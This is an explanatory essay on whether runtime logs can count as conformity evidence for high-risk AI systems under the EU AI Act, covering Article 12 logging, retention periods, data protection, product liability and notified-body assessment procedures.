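# Can runtime logs serve as conformity evidence for high-risk AI systems?

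## What are conformity assessment and runtime logs?

Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating that a product or system meets the legal requirements that apply to it. In the European Union, a manufacturer must complete it before selling a toy, a lift or a pacemaker, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, extends the same duty to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A runtime log is a record of events that a system generates automatically while it operates. It can include times, inputs, outputs, errors and cases where a user overrides a recommendation. Software companies often keep such logs to find faults, and it would be convenient if the logs could also help to show conformity. The difficulty is that conformity must be shown before sale, while most logs are created afterwards.

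### The New Legislative Framework

Most EU product laws follow a pattern called the New Legislative Framework. It rests on two acts of 9 July 2008: Regulation 765/2008, on accreditation and market surveillance, and the European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008). The Decision provides template definitions and procedures that legislators use when they write an act on a product such as toys or lifts, and manufacturers must then comply with that act. Goods under these acts carry the CE marking. ICAEW's *Updates to EU Blue Guide* (2022), a note from the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, lists machinery, gas appliances, medical equipment, toys and drones among them. The Blue Guide is the European Commission's handbook to the framework. It is not legally binding, but it is the usual starting point for interpreting the rules.

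A law of this kind states essential requirements, meaning results that the product must achieve, and leaves the technical means open. For example, the law requires that a toy for small children not choke them, while a standard sets the dimensions of the test cylinder that represents a child's throat. European standards bodies write such standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and products that follow it have a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers. Manufacturers may meet the requirements in another way, but then they have to describe and defend their own solution. A harmonised standard therefore largely settles which tests count as evidence. Most AI providers today have no such standard to follow, so they have to argue that their tests are adequate evidence.

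The presumption of conformity has limits. A member state can object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can withdraw the reference to that standard. An authority can also order a product off the market if it endangers people, even if it complies with every rule.

After the assessment, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the manufacturer's own statement, although buyers sometimes mistake it for official approval. For riskier products, the law also requires the involvement of a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out third-party conformity assessments. Notified bodies are usually private and paid by the manufacturer. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that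 scholars have criticised this contractual tie. The criticism was already familiar from the French breast-implant scandal.

Each member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that attests that a laboratory or certifier is competent for a specific activity. It assesses competence against standards such as EN ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and EN ISO/IEC 17065 for bodies that certify products. Accreditation is the preferred way to evaluate notified bodies, though member states may use other means. It covers organisations and the work they do, and does not extend to a log file written by a manufacturer's own product.

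Market surveillance begins once goods are on sale. A market surveillance authority can demand the technical documentation, typically for ten years after sale, and can order correction or withdrawal. An incomplete file is a breach in itself. Much of this work is checking paperwork. The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026) describes a sweep of nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, in which authorities looked for details such as a named responsible person in the EU. The sweep enforced a general safety law that is separate from the CE-marking system, but it illustrates what an authority can check at scale without inspecting the products themselves.

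### The assessment modules

The 2008 Decision sets out procedures for legislators to choose from, lettered A to H from least to most stringent. Several depend on the manufacturer's quality management system (QMS), the documented processes it uses to design, test, monitor and correct its products.

| Module | What the assessment examines | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Design and production, through the technical documentation and the manufacturer's own controls | Manufacturer alone |
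| B | A design, through documents, a specimen or both | Notified body |
| C | Production, against the design certified under B | Manufacturer alone |
| D | The QMS for production and final testing | Notified body, with periodic audits |
| E | The QMS for final inspection and testing only | Notified body, with periodic audits |
| F | Finished products: every one, or a random sample from each lot | Notified body |
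| G | A single product, design and build together | Notified body |
| H | The full QMS, from design to final testing | Notified body, with periodic audits |

Module B covers only the design, so a legislator pairs it with C, D, E or F for production. Most modules have variants. A1 and A2 add product tests, done either by an accredited in-house body or under a notified body's supervision, and H1 adds a design examination to the QMS audit.

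This scheme already uses machine-made records. The documentation under module A includes test reports, and under modules D and E the notified body may inspect test and calibration data repeatedly for as long as production lasts. But these records come from the laboratory and the factory, and they describe products before they reach customers. Nothing in the list requires an assessor to examine how a product behaves once a customer is using it.

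Modules C to F fit software poorly. They exist because manufactured units of the same product may differ. Copies of a program do not differ in that way, but the data people feed into it changes, and so does the program whenever the provider updates it. Jacobs and colleagues, who all work for the German Accreditation Body, point out that modules B, C, F and G do not require an audit of the QMS, including its arrangements for monitoring products after sale. An AI system inside a product assessed under one of those modules could therefore have escaped a check that the AI Act's procedures treat as central. The EU closed much of that gap within days of their article. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act so that the assessment of such products must also cover the QMS.

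### Records before and after sale

The terms "runtime log", "tool output", "technical documentation" and "post-market data" overlap because they classify different things. A runtime log is a record that the system itself produces as it runs. A tool output is a record produced by software that someone uses to build, test or monitor the system, such as a test report, an evaluation score or a monitoring alert. Technical documentation is the file in which the provider shows how its system meets the requirements, and it can contain both logs and tool outputs. Post-market data are whatever the provider collects about performance after sale, so only their date distinguishes them from the other records. For example, if a program counts the errors in last month's logs from a system already on sale, the count is both a tool output and post-market data.

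Before the first sale, the manufacturer of a small camera drone, for example, has drawings, a risk analysis, a laboratory report on the battery and results from software that simulated a rotor failure. It also has runtime logs of position, voltage and motor speed from prototypes its engineers flew. All of this can go into the technical documentation, but the logs come from only a few machines, flown by staff on days the staff chose.

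Then the drone goes on sale, and customers fly it over salt water, in February, with a battery left overnight in a car. Flight logs accumulate, along with complaints, returned units and the results of any sample tests the manufacturer runs on drones already sold. Suppose the logs show that the motors cut out below minus five degrees. That may be the best available evidence on whether the drone is safe in the cold, but it arrives months after the manufacturer signed a declaration that the drone met the safety requirements.

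Under the 2008 template, a product must carry the CE marking before it is first supplied on the EU market. The assessment behind the marking must also be finished by then, so it cannot include logs from ordinary use.

The line between assessment before sale and logging after it is not always clear. The AI Act allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions, under safeguards, at any time before sale, so operating records can exist by then. A substantial modification triggers a fresh assessment, and the earlier version may already have years of logs, although they describe that earlier version. In series production, the manufacturer marks each drone separately, so a drone that leaves the factory in December is marked after the February logs from earlier units are in. The European Parliament and Council also provided in 2008 that the declaration of conformity must be "continuously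 updated".

Under the template, a manufacturer with reason to believe that a product does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. Bad data collected after sale can therefore undo a declaration of conformity, but the template has no rule that lets good data replace the assessment.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

The AI Act applies this apparatus to a minority of AI systems, which become high-risk by one of two routes.

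Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by one of the existing product laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and if that law also requires a third-party assessment of the product. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The July 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component by excluding AI systems that only make a product more convenient or efficient, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The amendment also moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the AI Act itself hardly applies. The Commission is to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules instead, to apply by 2 August 2028.

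Jacobs and colleagues object that this route relies on judgements of risk in laws written with other hazards in mind. If a product did not already need third-party assessment, adding an AI safety component does not make that component high-risk, even if the AI is the most dangerous part of the product. The objection seems right, though legislators can close the gap by requiring third-party assessment for AI in a sectoral law, as they did in the Machinery Regulation for certain self-learning safety functions.

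Annex III, the other route to high-risk status, covers uses in areas including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services and law enforcement. Software that sorts CVs, marks exams or scores applicants for credit can fall under it. A listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses its own system without a notified body.

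The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. No provider has yet had to show an assessor a runtime log under these rules, so evidence on how assessors treat such records has to come from older product laws.

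The high-risk rules do not apply to systems on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A credit-scoring system first sold to banks in 2026 and significantly redesigned in 2029 would have three years of operating logs at its first conformity assessment, but all of them would come from the old design.

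### Three questions about a log

Whether a log "counts" for compliance can mean at least three things:

- Is logging itself required?
- May a log be used as evidence that some other requirement is met?
- Is the log enough to prove the point?

A high-risk AI system can meet one requirement of the AI Act and still fail others. For example, Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically. If a company's CV-sorting software can do so as the Article demands, the company has met that requirement, but it has not yet shown whether the software is accurate or treats older applicants fairly.

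The texts do not rule out using the log as evidence for those other points. The 2008 Decision sets out what technical documentation must contain "at least", so a company can add further material. The amended Article 11 of the AI Act defines the documentation by its purpose, which is to demonstrate compliance and to give authorities and notified bodies what they need in "a clear and comprehensive form". Forty million raw entries would not meet the demand for clarity and are of little use to an assessor, so the company would have to submit some analysis of them. The assessor would then have to consider the reliability of the analysis as well as that of the log.

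Proving conformity with logs is much harder. Suppose the hiring software records a score for every applicant, the version that produced it and each time a recruiter overruled it. Those entries are good evidence that the software ran and that recruiters could and did intervene, but poor evidence that it ranks strong candidates above weak ones, because employers never find out how rejected applicants would have done the job. The assessor would also want some reason to believe that the file is complete, because the company wrote the logging code and decided which events to record.

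## What does the AI Act require to be logged, kept and handed over?

The AI Act requires every high-risk system to be able to keep a log, but it leaves most decisions about the log to the provider, the company that develops the system and markets it under its own name. Article 12, the main rule, has three paragraphs, and the last applies to only one kind of product. Other articles set how long logs must be kept and who may ask to see them.

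### Article 12 clause by clause

The first paragraph of *Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This requirement applies to the design, so a system can meet it even if a customer has switched logging off. Two other articles partly address this. One requires the provider to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs in the instructions for use. The other requires the deployer, the organisation using the system under its own authority, to follow those instructions.

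The second paragraph gives logging three purposes. The log must help identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification. It must also support post-market monitoring (the provider's planned collection and analysis of performance data after sale) and help the deployer monitor the system in use. All three purposes concern a system already in operation, and none is to supply evidence for the assessment before sale.

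The third paragraph sets minimum log fields for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The system must be able to record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work.

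Suppose such a system scans 40,000 faces at a railway station and flags twelve. The log would hold twelve images and the names of the people who checked them. An auditor could work out how many of the twelve were wrong, but not how many wanted people the system missed, because the required minimum covers only input that led to a match. The minimum also omits the number of faces scanned, the similarity scores, the threshold for a match and the software version. There is a good reason not to log the other 39,988 faces, since that log would itself be a surveillance database. Still, this is the most detailed logging rule in the Act, and a provider could meet it without recording enough to calculate an error rate.

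For all other high-risk systems, the Act does not list the fields to log. Article 12 sets no rules on file format, how often to record, protecting entries against alteration or showing that none are missing. Article 15 requires systems to withstand unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance, but this does not cover edits by the provider, who has the best opportunity to change a log and sometimes the strongest motive.

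### What the guidance and draft standards add

A non-binding guide to records from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025) adds some detail. It recommends that a provider decide, for each measure in its risk management system, whether it needs evidence of some event. If so, the provider defines the record's purpose, scope and fields and names someone responsible for it. Typical fields are the time, the software version and settings, the source of the input, the output, errors and attempts at unauthorised access.

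The logs in the guide's worked examples differ in how much they could prove. For a system that delivers insulin, AESIA proposes logging each dose and the patient's blood glucose before and after it. These entries record an outcome, so they are direct evidence of whether the doses were right. For a system that recommends employees for promotion, the proposed log contains candidates' profiles, their scores, the final decisions and an alert if the system keeps favouring one gender or ethnic group. This log could show that one group is favoured but, as with hiring software, it records no outcome for the people turned down.

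AESIA also lists integrity among its principles, meaning that records are accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes. In its example of facial recognition for workplace attendance, it suggests that the system's developers could be responsible for the record's accuracy and integrity. This makes sense as engineering because the developers know the code, but it makes the log weak evidence because they would be vouching for records that might show faults in their own product.

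Two draft standards give more detail. The European one is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) circulated for comment in May 2026. It defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur, so a missing hourly signal from a sensor is an event. A hazard that the system never detected is harder to log unless another component monitors for it.

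The draft also defines traceability for the purposes of Article 12. The logs should allow a provider or an authority to verify that the system operated "in conformity with the version placed on the market" and within its intended purpose. A log that fully met this aim would show that the system in use was the one the provider had assessed, even if that system ranked older applicants unfairly.

CEN's draft is stricter than the Act on retention. It requires the provider to examine each hazardous situation it has identified and, if the possible harm is irreversible, to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log.

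The other draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), is an international standard on AI system logging, numbered ISO/IEC 24970, and the European draft refers to it. It groups the triggers for logging under three headings:

- **Operation:** software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their results.
- **Automated monitoring:** signs of bias, inputs from outside the system's intended domain, and drift, the gradual loss of fit between a model and the data it receives.
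- **Human oversight:** interventions by the people who supervise the system.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what an error entry should contain under the international draft: the error's severity, the operation that failed, any retries and the steps taken to recover. Some other provisions are recommendations, worded with "should" instead of the "shall" that standards use for requirements. For example, log entries "should" carry timestamps and "should" follow the order of events where technically feasible.

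The international draft also requires the provider to explain and justify, in the technical documentation, how it chose the events to log and how accurate its timestamps are. The documentation must also specify how the system handles failures, such as the log's memory filling up. For a conformity assessment, these explanations may be more useful than the log entries, because they exist before the first sale. For example, an assessor could learn from the documentation alone that a system overwrites its oldest entries when memory fills up, which is a real weakness. The explanations are limited, however, because developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running, as the draft's introduction acknowledges.

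Neither standard is finished. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international text had reached its final draft, while the European one had only just gone out for comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed both as under development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's project page, lists the European version of the international standard as a final draft. prEN 18229-1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. Those dates would leave providers of Annex III systems about six months before the high-risk rules apply to them on 2 December 2027, even though CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies in charge of the work, had adopted exceptional measures to speed it up.

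Neither standard has been cited in the EU's Official Journal, so neither gives a presumption of conformity yet. Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, does. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported that the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026. A provider can design its logs around the drafts, but it would have to defend the result as its own solution.

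### Who keeps the log and who can see it

Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces in full, obliges providers to keep the logs their systems generate "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records financial services law already requires. Neither Article specifies when the six months begin, but the natural reading is that they run from the date of each entry. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets longer minimum periods for some of the logs it requires.

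Control of the logs depends largely on where the software runs. If a recruiter uses a CV-sorting service on the provider's servers, the provider probably holds the log. If a hospital installs a system on its own machines, the provider may never see an entry unless the contract gives it access. Without access, the provider is not in breach of Article 19, but it has no logs to present as evidence.

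Article 21 requires providers to give an authority, on reasoned request, all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity. A separate paragraph requires them, on the same basis, to give access to the logs under their control. This separation suggests that legislators did not see logs as the core of the proof, though a log could fall under both paragraphs. Deployers have a general duty to cooperate, and authorities can also use their ordinary market surveillance powers to demand data from them. No one receives logs routinely, so an authority has to know that it has a reason to ask for them.

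The post-market monitoring required by Article 72 comes closest to treating operating records as evidence of conformity. The provider must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so that it can evaluate whether the system continues to comply. Deployers can supply some of this data, although the Article exempts the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. Deployers must inform the provider "where relevant", which is a much weaker duty than sending it every log. A provider whose customers run the software themselves may therefore have to monitor compliance using only the data those customers choose to share.

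The Act requires documents to be kept much longer than logs. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management system documentation and the declaration of conformity for ten years after it puts the system on the market. The post-market monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the ten-year rule covers it. Article 18 does not list the data the provider collects under the plan.

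### A harm that surfaces in month nine

In a hypothetical case, a water company buys an AI system in 2028 to warn staff when tap water becomes corrosive enough to dissolve lead from old pipes. The system is high-risk under Annex III because it is a safety component in the supply of water. In January 2029 the provider installs an update that misreads one sensor, and for three weeks the system gives no warning. Both companies delete log entries after six months, so by the end of July the entries for January are gone. In September, blood tests at a local clinic show raised lead levels in a group of children.

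| Record | Minimum period | What investigators find in September |
|---|---|---|
| Logs held by the provider or the water company | Six months | Nothing from January |
| Data collected for post-market monitoring | None fixed | Whatever the provider chose to keep |
| Technical documentation, with test reports and the monitoring plan | Ten years after sale | The whole file |
| Documentation of the quality management system | Ten years after sale | The procedures for testing and releasing updates |

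The investigators can read how the provider designed and tested the system. If the provider has kept the January version of the software and the water company has kept the sensor readings, the investigators can rerun that software on those readings and discover the fault. But the rerun won't show what appeared on the control-room screen on a particular night, or whether an employee saw a warning and dismissed it. Those facts may determine how much blame each company bears.

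It is unclear whether the provider broke the law by deleting the entries. The Act requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Lead poisoning often comes to light slowly, so an authority could argue that six months was too short for a lead monitor. The provider could answer that the Act gives no other figure. The case would be easier to decide under the European draft standard, because lead can permanently damage children's brains and the provider would have had to keep the logs until someone could detect such harm.

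The missing entries also complicate the incident report. Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than fifteen days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, or ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but without January's logs it may struggle to judge whether a link is likely. Article 73 also bars the provider from altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes before it has informed the authorities. No matching rule stops the deletion of logs, so unless someone switches off automatic deletion, it will keep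 erasing entries from the spring as the investigation starts.

### The pull of data protection law

A CV-sorting system's log consists almost entirely of personal data, whereas the corrosion monitor's log contains almost none. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows an organisation to keep data on identifiable people only as long as its purpose requires. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act expressly allow data protection law to change the retention period.

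During the first six months, the provider can normally cite the AI Act as its reason for keeping the log. After that it needs another reason, which might be checking for bias over a full hiring season or defending a lawsuit. The GDPR lets an organisation refuse to erase data that it needs for legal claims, but keeping every applicant's profile for ten years in case somebody sues would be much harder to justify. The maximum fine is also higher for keeping personal data too long (€20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover under the GDPR) than for failing to keep logs (€15 million or 3% under the AI Act).

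One compromise is to remove names and other identifiers from old entries, a process both draft standards define. The log can still be used for some purposes, such as counting how often recruiters overrule the software, but a rejected applicant can no longer find her own entry. If the provider has also removed ages, nobody can check whether the software marked older people down.

### What the Product Liability Directive rewards

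Liability law might give companies a reason to keep logs, because a company that has to defend its product in court needs evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date.

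Under Article 9 of the Directive, once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and courts must protect trade secrets. A court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, so raw log entries may again not be enough.

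Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the court must presume some of these in certain cases. It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

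Suppose the children's parents sue the provider of the corrosion monitor. The provider looks worse off if it never built a logging function than if it built one and later erased the logs. If it still has January's logs and withholds them, the court will presume that the system was defective. If the system never had a logging function, the court will probably presume the same, because the Directive's recitals give a missing but legally required logging function as an example of a breach that triggers the presumption. But if the provider built the function and erased the entries in July on a fixed schedule, it has no logs at its disposal, so the presumption for non-disclosure probably does not apply. The parents could still rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, and some national courts may draw their own conclusions from destroyed evidence.

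Keeping the logs can help a provider whose product worked. They might show that the warning went out and that the water company's staff ignored it, which could defeat the claim altogether. The provider can also be sued for many years. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their rights expire ten years after the product reached the market, or twenty-five if an injury was slow to appear. But the provider has to choose how long to keep the logs before it knows whether they will help or hurt its case.

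For many high-risk systems, the Directive does not offset data protection law, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A person whom hiring software unfairly rejects therefore cannot sue under it. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order providers and users of high-risk systems to disclose and preserve evidence in a wider range of claims. It withdrew that proposal in 2025.

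The new liability rules will start to apply about a year before the AI Act's logging and retention duties. A provider that sells an AI system in January 2027 will be subject to the liability rules but not yet to those duties. Unless some other law requires a log, its absence will not count as a breach of a safety requirement.

Under these rules, a provider benefits from adopting a short deletion schedule early and making an exception for entries around incidents it knows about. This satisfies the six-month minimum, reduces the risk under the GDPR and leaves little for a future claimant to obtain. The strongest argument against it is that six months may not suit the system's purpose, but a provider can take that risk until an authority or a court rules on what period does. The surviving entries will come mostly from days when somebody complained, so they may help to find the cause of a failure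 but are a poor sample of how the system normally performs.

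## Where do logs enter the AI Act's conformity procedures?

Article 43 of the AI Act determines who checks the evidence before a high-risk system goes on sale. For some systems the provider checks it alone, and for others a notified body, or a public authority acting as one, does so. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from an international law firm, gives the Article as it has stood since July. Neither Article 43 nor the two annexes that set out the Act's own procedures mention runtime logs. A log can still reach an assessor as test data, as "further evidence" or as audit material, depending on the system. Three examples cover the main routes: a tool that screens CVs, a system that recognises faces in a railway station, and software that looks for strokes on brain scans.

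### The CV-screening tool

Recruitment falls under point 4 of Annex III. For systems under points 2 to 8, Article 43 prescribes internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and to examine its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. The provider must also verify that the development process and post-market monitoring are consistent with that documentation.

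A log can help with examination of the documentation. Suppose an employer runs the tool for four months before it goes on sale, while its recruiters decide without seeing the scores. The provider can compare the logged scores with the recruiters' choices, check whether the tool marked women down more often than the recruiters did, and add the analysis to the documentation. Article 60 allows such a trial if the market surveillance authority approves the plan. The trial may last up to six months and be extended by up to six more, and the people involved must normally give informed consent. The log would therefore cover only applicants who agreed to take part, at one employer, in one hiring season.

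At a first assessment, the provider can check post-market monitoring only by comparing its monitoring plan with the rest of the file, although this check seems to require operating records.

No outsider sees any of this before the tool goes on sale. If the provider left three unfavorable weeks out of its analysis, an authority could find out only by requesting the file and the log later. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only one check of the QMS and no later audits.

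Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to subject systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III to all or part of the notified-body procedure without new legislation. It must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Logs that authorities obtain from failed systems could support such a move, but a shortage of assessors would count against it.

### The face-recognition system

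Remote biometric identification falls under point 1 of Annex III, the only point in that annex for which Article 43 provides for a notified body. The provider may choose between internal control and the notified-body procedure in Annex VII if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. Those requirements apply to the system itself and include data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission can adopt common specifications when harmonised standards are missing. If neither exists, or the provider has applied only part of a standard, it must follow Annex VII.

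For now, a provider cannot choose to assess its own face-recognition system. The only standard the Commission has cited for high-risk systems, EN 18286, covers the quality management system, which is a Section 3 requirement. Once the Commission has also cited standards for the Section 2 requirements, including those on logging, a provider that applied them all could assess the system itself. Fewer outsiders would then have to examine the evidence.

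The intended user also determines who acts as the notified body. If the system is for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority takes that role. In many member states, this authority could be the data protection authority. For other users, the provider chooses a notified body.

### Annex VII point by point

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page sets out two linked assessments, one of the provider's quality management system and one of the AI system's technical documentation, followed by audits.

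Point 3 covers the QMS. The provider submits its procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The notified body decides whether the procedures satisfy Article 17, whose requirements include testing, record-keeping, incident reporting and post-market monitoring. At this stage, the notified body mostly looks at how the provider plans to use its logs, including who will read them, how often, and which findings will lead to a correction. Actual logs can show that a procedure works. For example, the provider might show an alert from a trial and the repair an engineer made in response.

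Point 4 covers the technical documentation, and points 4.3 to 4.5 give the notified body increasingly intrusive ways to check it.

Point 4.3 gives the notified body "full access" to the training, validation and testing data sets, remotely if appropriate, where this is relevant and necessary for its task. A log falls under this right if the provider used it in one of those data sets. For example, if the provider recorded three weeks of a trial at the station, labelled the faces and calculated its error rate from them, the recordings are testing data and the notified body can access them. If the provider tested the system on photographs it had bought and left the trial log in an archive, point 4.3 does not cover the log.

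Point 4.4 is broader because it lets the notified body require the provider to supply "further evidence" or carry out further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. An assessor who reads that the trial produced one false match per 10,000 faces could use this point to ask for the trial log and the number of faces scanned, which the Act's minimum log fields omit. The assessor could also feed its own images into the system and, knowing exactly what it put in, check whether the log recorded every event correctly. A log from such a test is better evidence of whether the logging function works than any log the provider could supply.

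Under point 4.5, the notified body can get access to the model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after "all other reasonable means" have proved insufficient. A trial log is arguably one of those means, in which case the notified body should ask for it first. If it then gets access to the model, it could rerun inputs from the log and check whether the outputs match the logged ones.

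If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate and may attach conditions to it. The certificate and its annexes must contain, where applicable, the information needed for "control of the AI system while in use". A notified body could perhaps rely on this to make a certificate conditional on keeping particular logs for two years, though nothing in the Annex suggests that legislators intended this.

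The notified body sees logs from ordinary use mainly under point 5, on surveillance. It periodically audits the provider, at intervals the Annex does not fix, to check that the provider maintains and applies the approved QMS. The provider must admit the auditors to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems and share "all necessary information". If the approved procedures require an engineer to review false matches every week, an auditor can ask for last quarter's logs and the engineer's notes on them.

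In such an audit, the log mainly shows whether the provider followed its own procedures. But if it leads the notified body to find that the system no longer meets the requirements, Article 44 requires the body to suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. Auditors may also run additional tests on the certified system, and could use a log with a rising number of false matches to decide what to test. But Annex VII gives them no right to enter the railway's control room, and if the railway keeps the logs on its own servers, the provider may have little to show them.

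A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and extending it requires a reassessment. By then the system may have run for years, but the Act's minimum retention period for logs is six months. The assessor may therefore find only the most recent logs, unless the provider's own procedures required it to keep more.

### Notified bodies and authorities compared

Article 21 lets authorities demand the logs that a provider controls. Annex VII does not give notified bodies an equivalent right, although their other rights are similar to those of a market surveillance authority.

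| Evidence | Notified body | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Receives it with the application | Can demand it |
| Training, validation and testing data | Full access where necessary | Full access where necessary |
| The inside of the system | Model and parameters, as a last resort | Source code, as a last resort |
| Runtime logs | No express right | Express right to logs the provider controls |

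"Further evidence" in point 4.4 is better read as including logs, because the point does not limit the kind of evidence a notified body may require. A provider could argue that legislators left out logs on purpose, since they named data sets and models where they wanted notified bodies to have access. Before the first sale, the notified body has considerable leverage because it can refuse the certificate if it does not get what it needs, but the only logs then come from tests and trials. More informative logs exist after the sale, but the notified body is in a weaker position to get them because it has to show that they are necessary for an audit of the QMS.

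For police systems the difference largely disappears, because the authority that acts as the notified body is also the market surveillance authority and has an express right to logs in that role.

### The diagnostic device

Software that looks for strokes on brain scans is a medical device. GMP Publishing's *EU* summarises guidance from the EU's medical-device coordination group and the AI Board, under which such software is high-risk under the AI Act if medical-device law requires a notified body to assess it. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), a summary of the same guidance, notes that the AI Act does not change the device's class under medical-device law.

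The manufacturer follows the medical-device procedure, and the AI Act's Section 2 requirements become part of it. Team-NB, an association of medical-device notified bodies, describes this as a single integrated procedure. According to OpenRegulatory, the manufacturer can add the AI Act's controls to its existing quality management system, technical documentation and post-market system, as long as it fully covers both sets of requirements. One assessor can therefore read the clinical evidence and the AI documentation together.

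A trial log can be much stronger evidence here than for the CV tool, because doctors usually find out whether the patient had a stroke. Suppose three hospitals run the software without showing its results to staff, and the log records each scan, the software's output and the time. If the manufacturer links the log to the final diagnoses, the notified body can see how many strokes the software missed and how quickly it flagged the others. But most of the proof depends on the hospitals' diagnoses, and the notified body has to check how the manufacturer matched them to the log. Since July 2026, Article 60 has also allowed real-world testing of AI in products such as medical devices, although the medical-device rules on trials still apply.

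After sale, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and can ask for logs, as it could for the station system. Here too, the body depends on what the manufacturer has collected.

This route could still change, because the European Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify the medical-device rules would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws (see the accompanying *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation*, 2025).

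### Checking the product and the organisation

For products such as the diagnostic device, the outcome depends on Article 43(3), which the July amendment rewrote. Before the amendment, Jacobs and colleagues compared the procedures in every product law to which the AI Act fully applies. Annex VII largely mirrors module H1 of the 2008 template, but they found that the product laws rarely offer H1. The laws on lifts and cableways are among the exceptions. Many products could instead go through modules that examine the product but not the organisation that makes it.

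They regard this as a serious flaw for AI. If a system keeps learning, or nobody can fully predict its behaviour, a single inspection is inconclusive. Its performance may decline after sale, for example because its outputs influence its later training data and make it more biased. The assessor also needs to know how the provider detects and handles such changes, and someone has to keep checking that the provider does so. The argument is most convincing for systems that change after sale. A fixed model does not deteriorate by itself, but it can become less accurate when its inputs change, for example if a hospital buys a new scanner.

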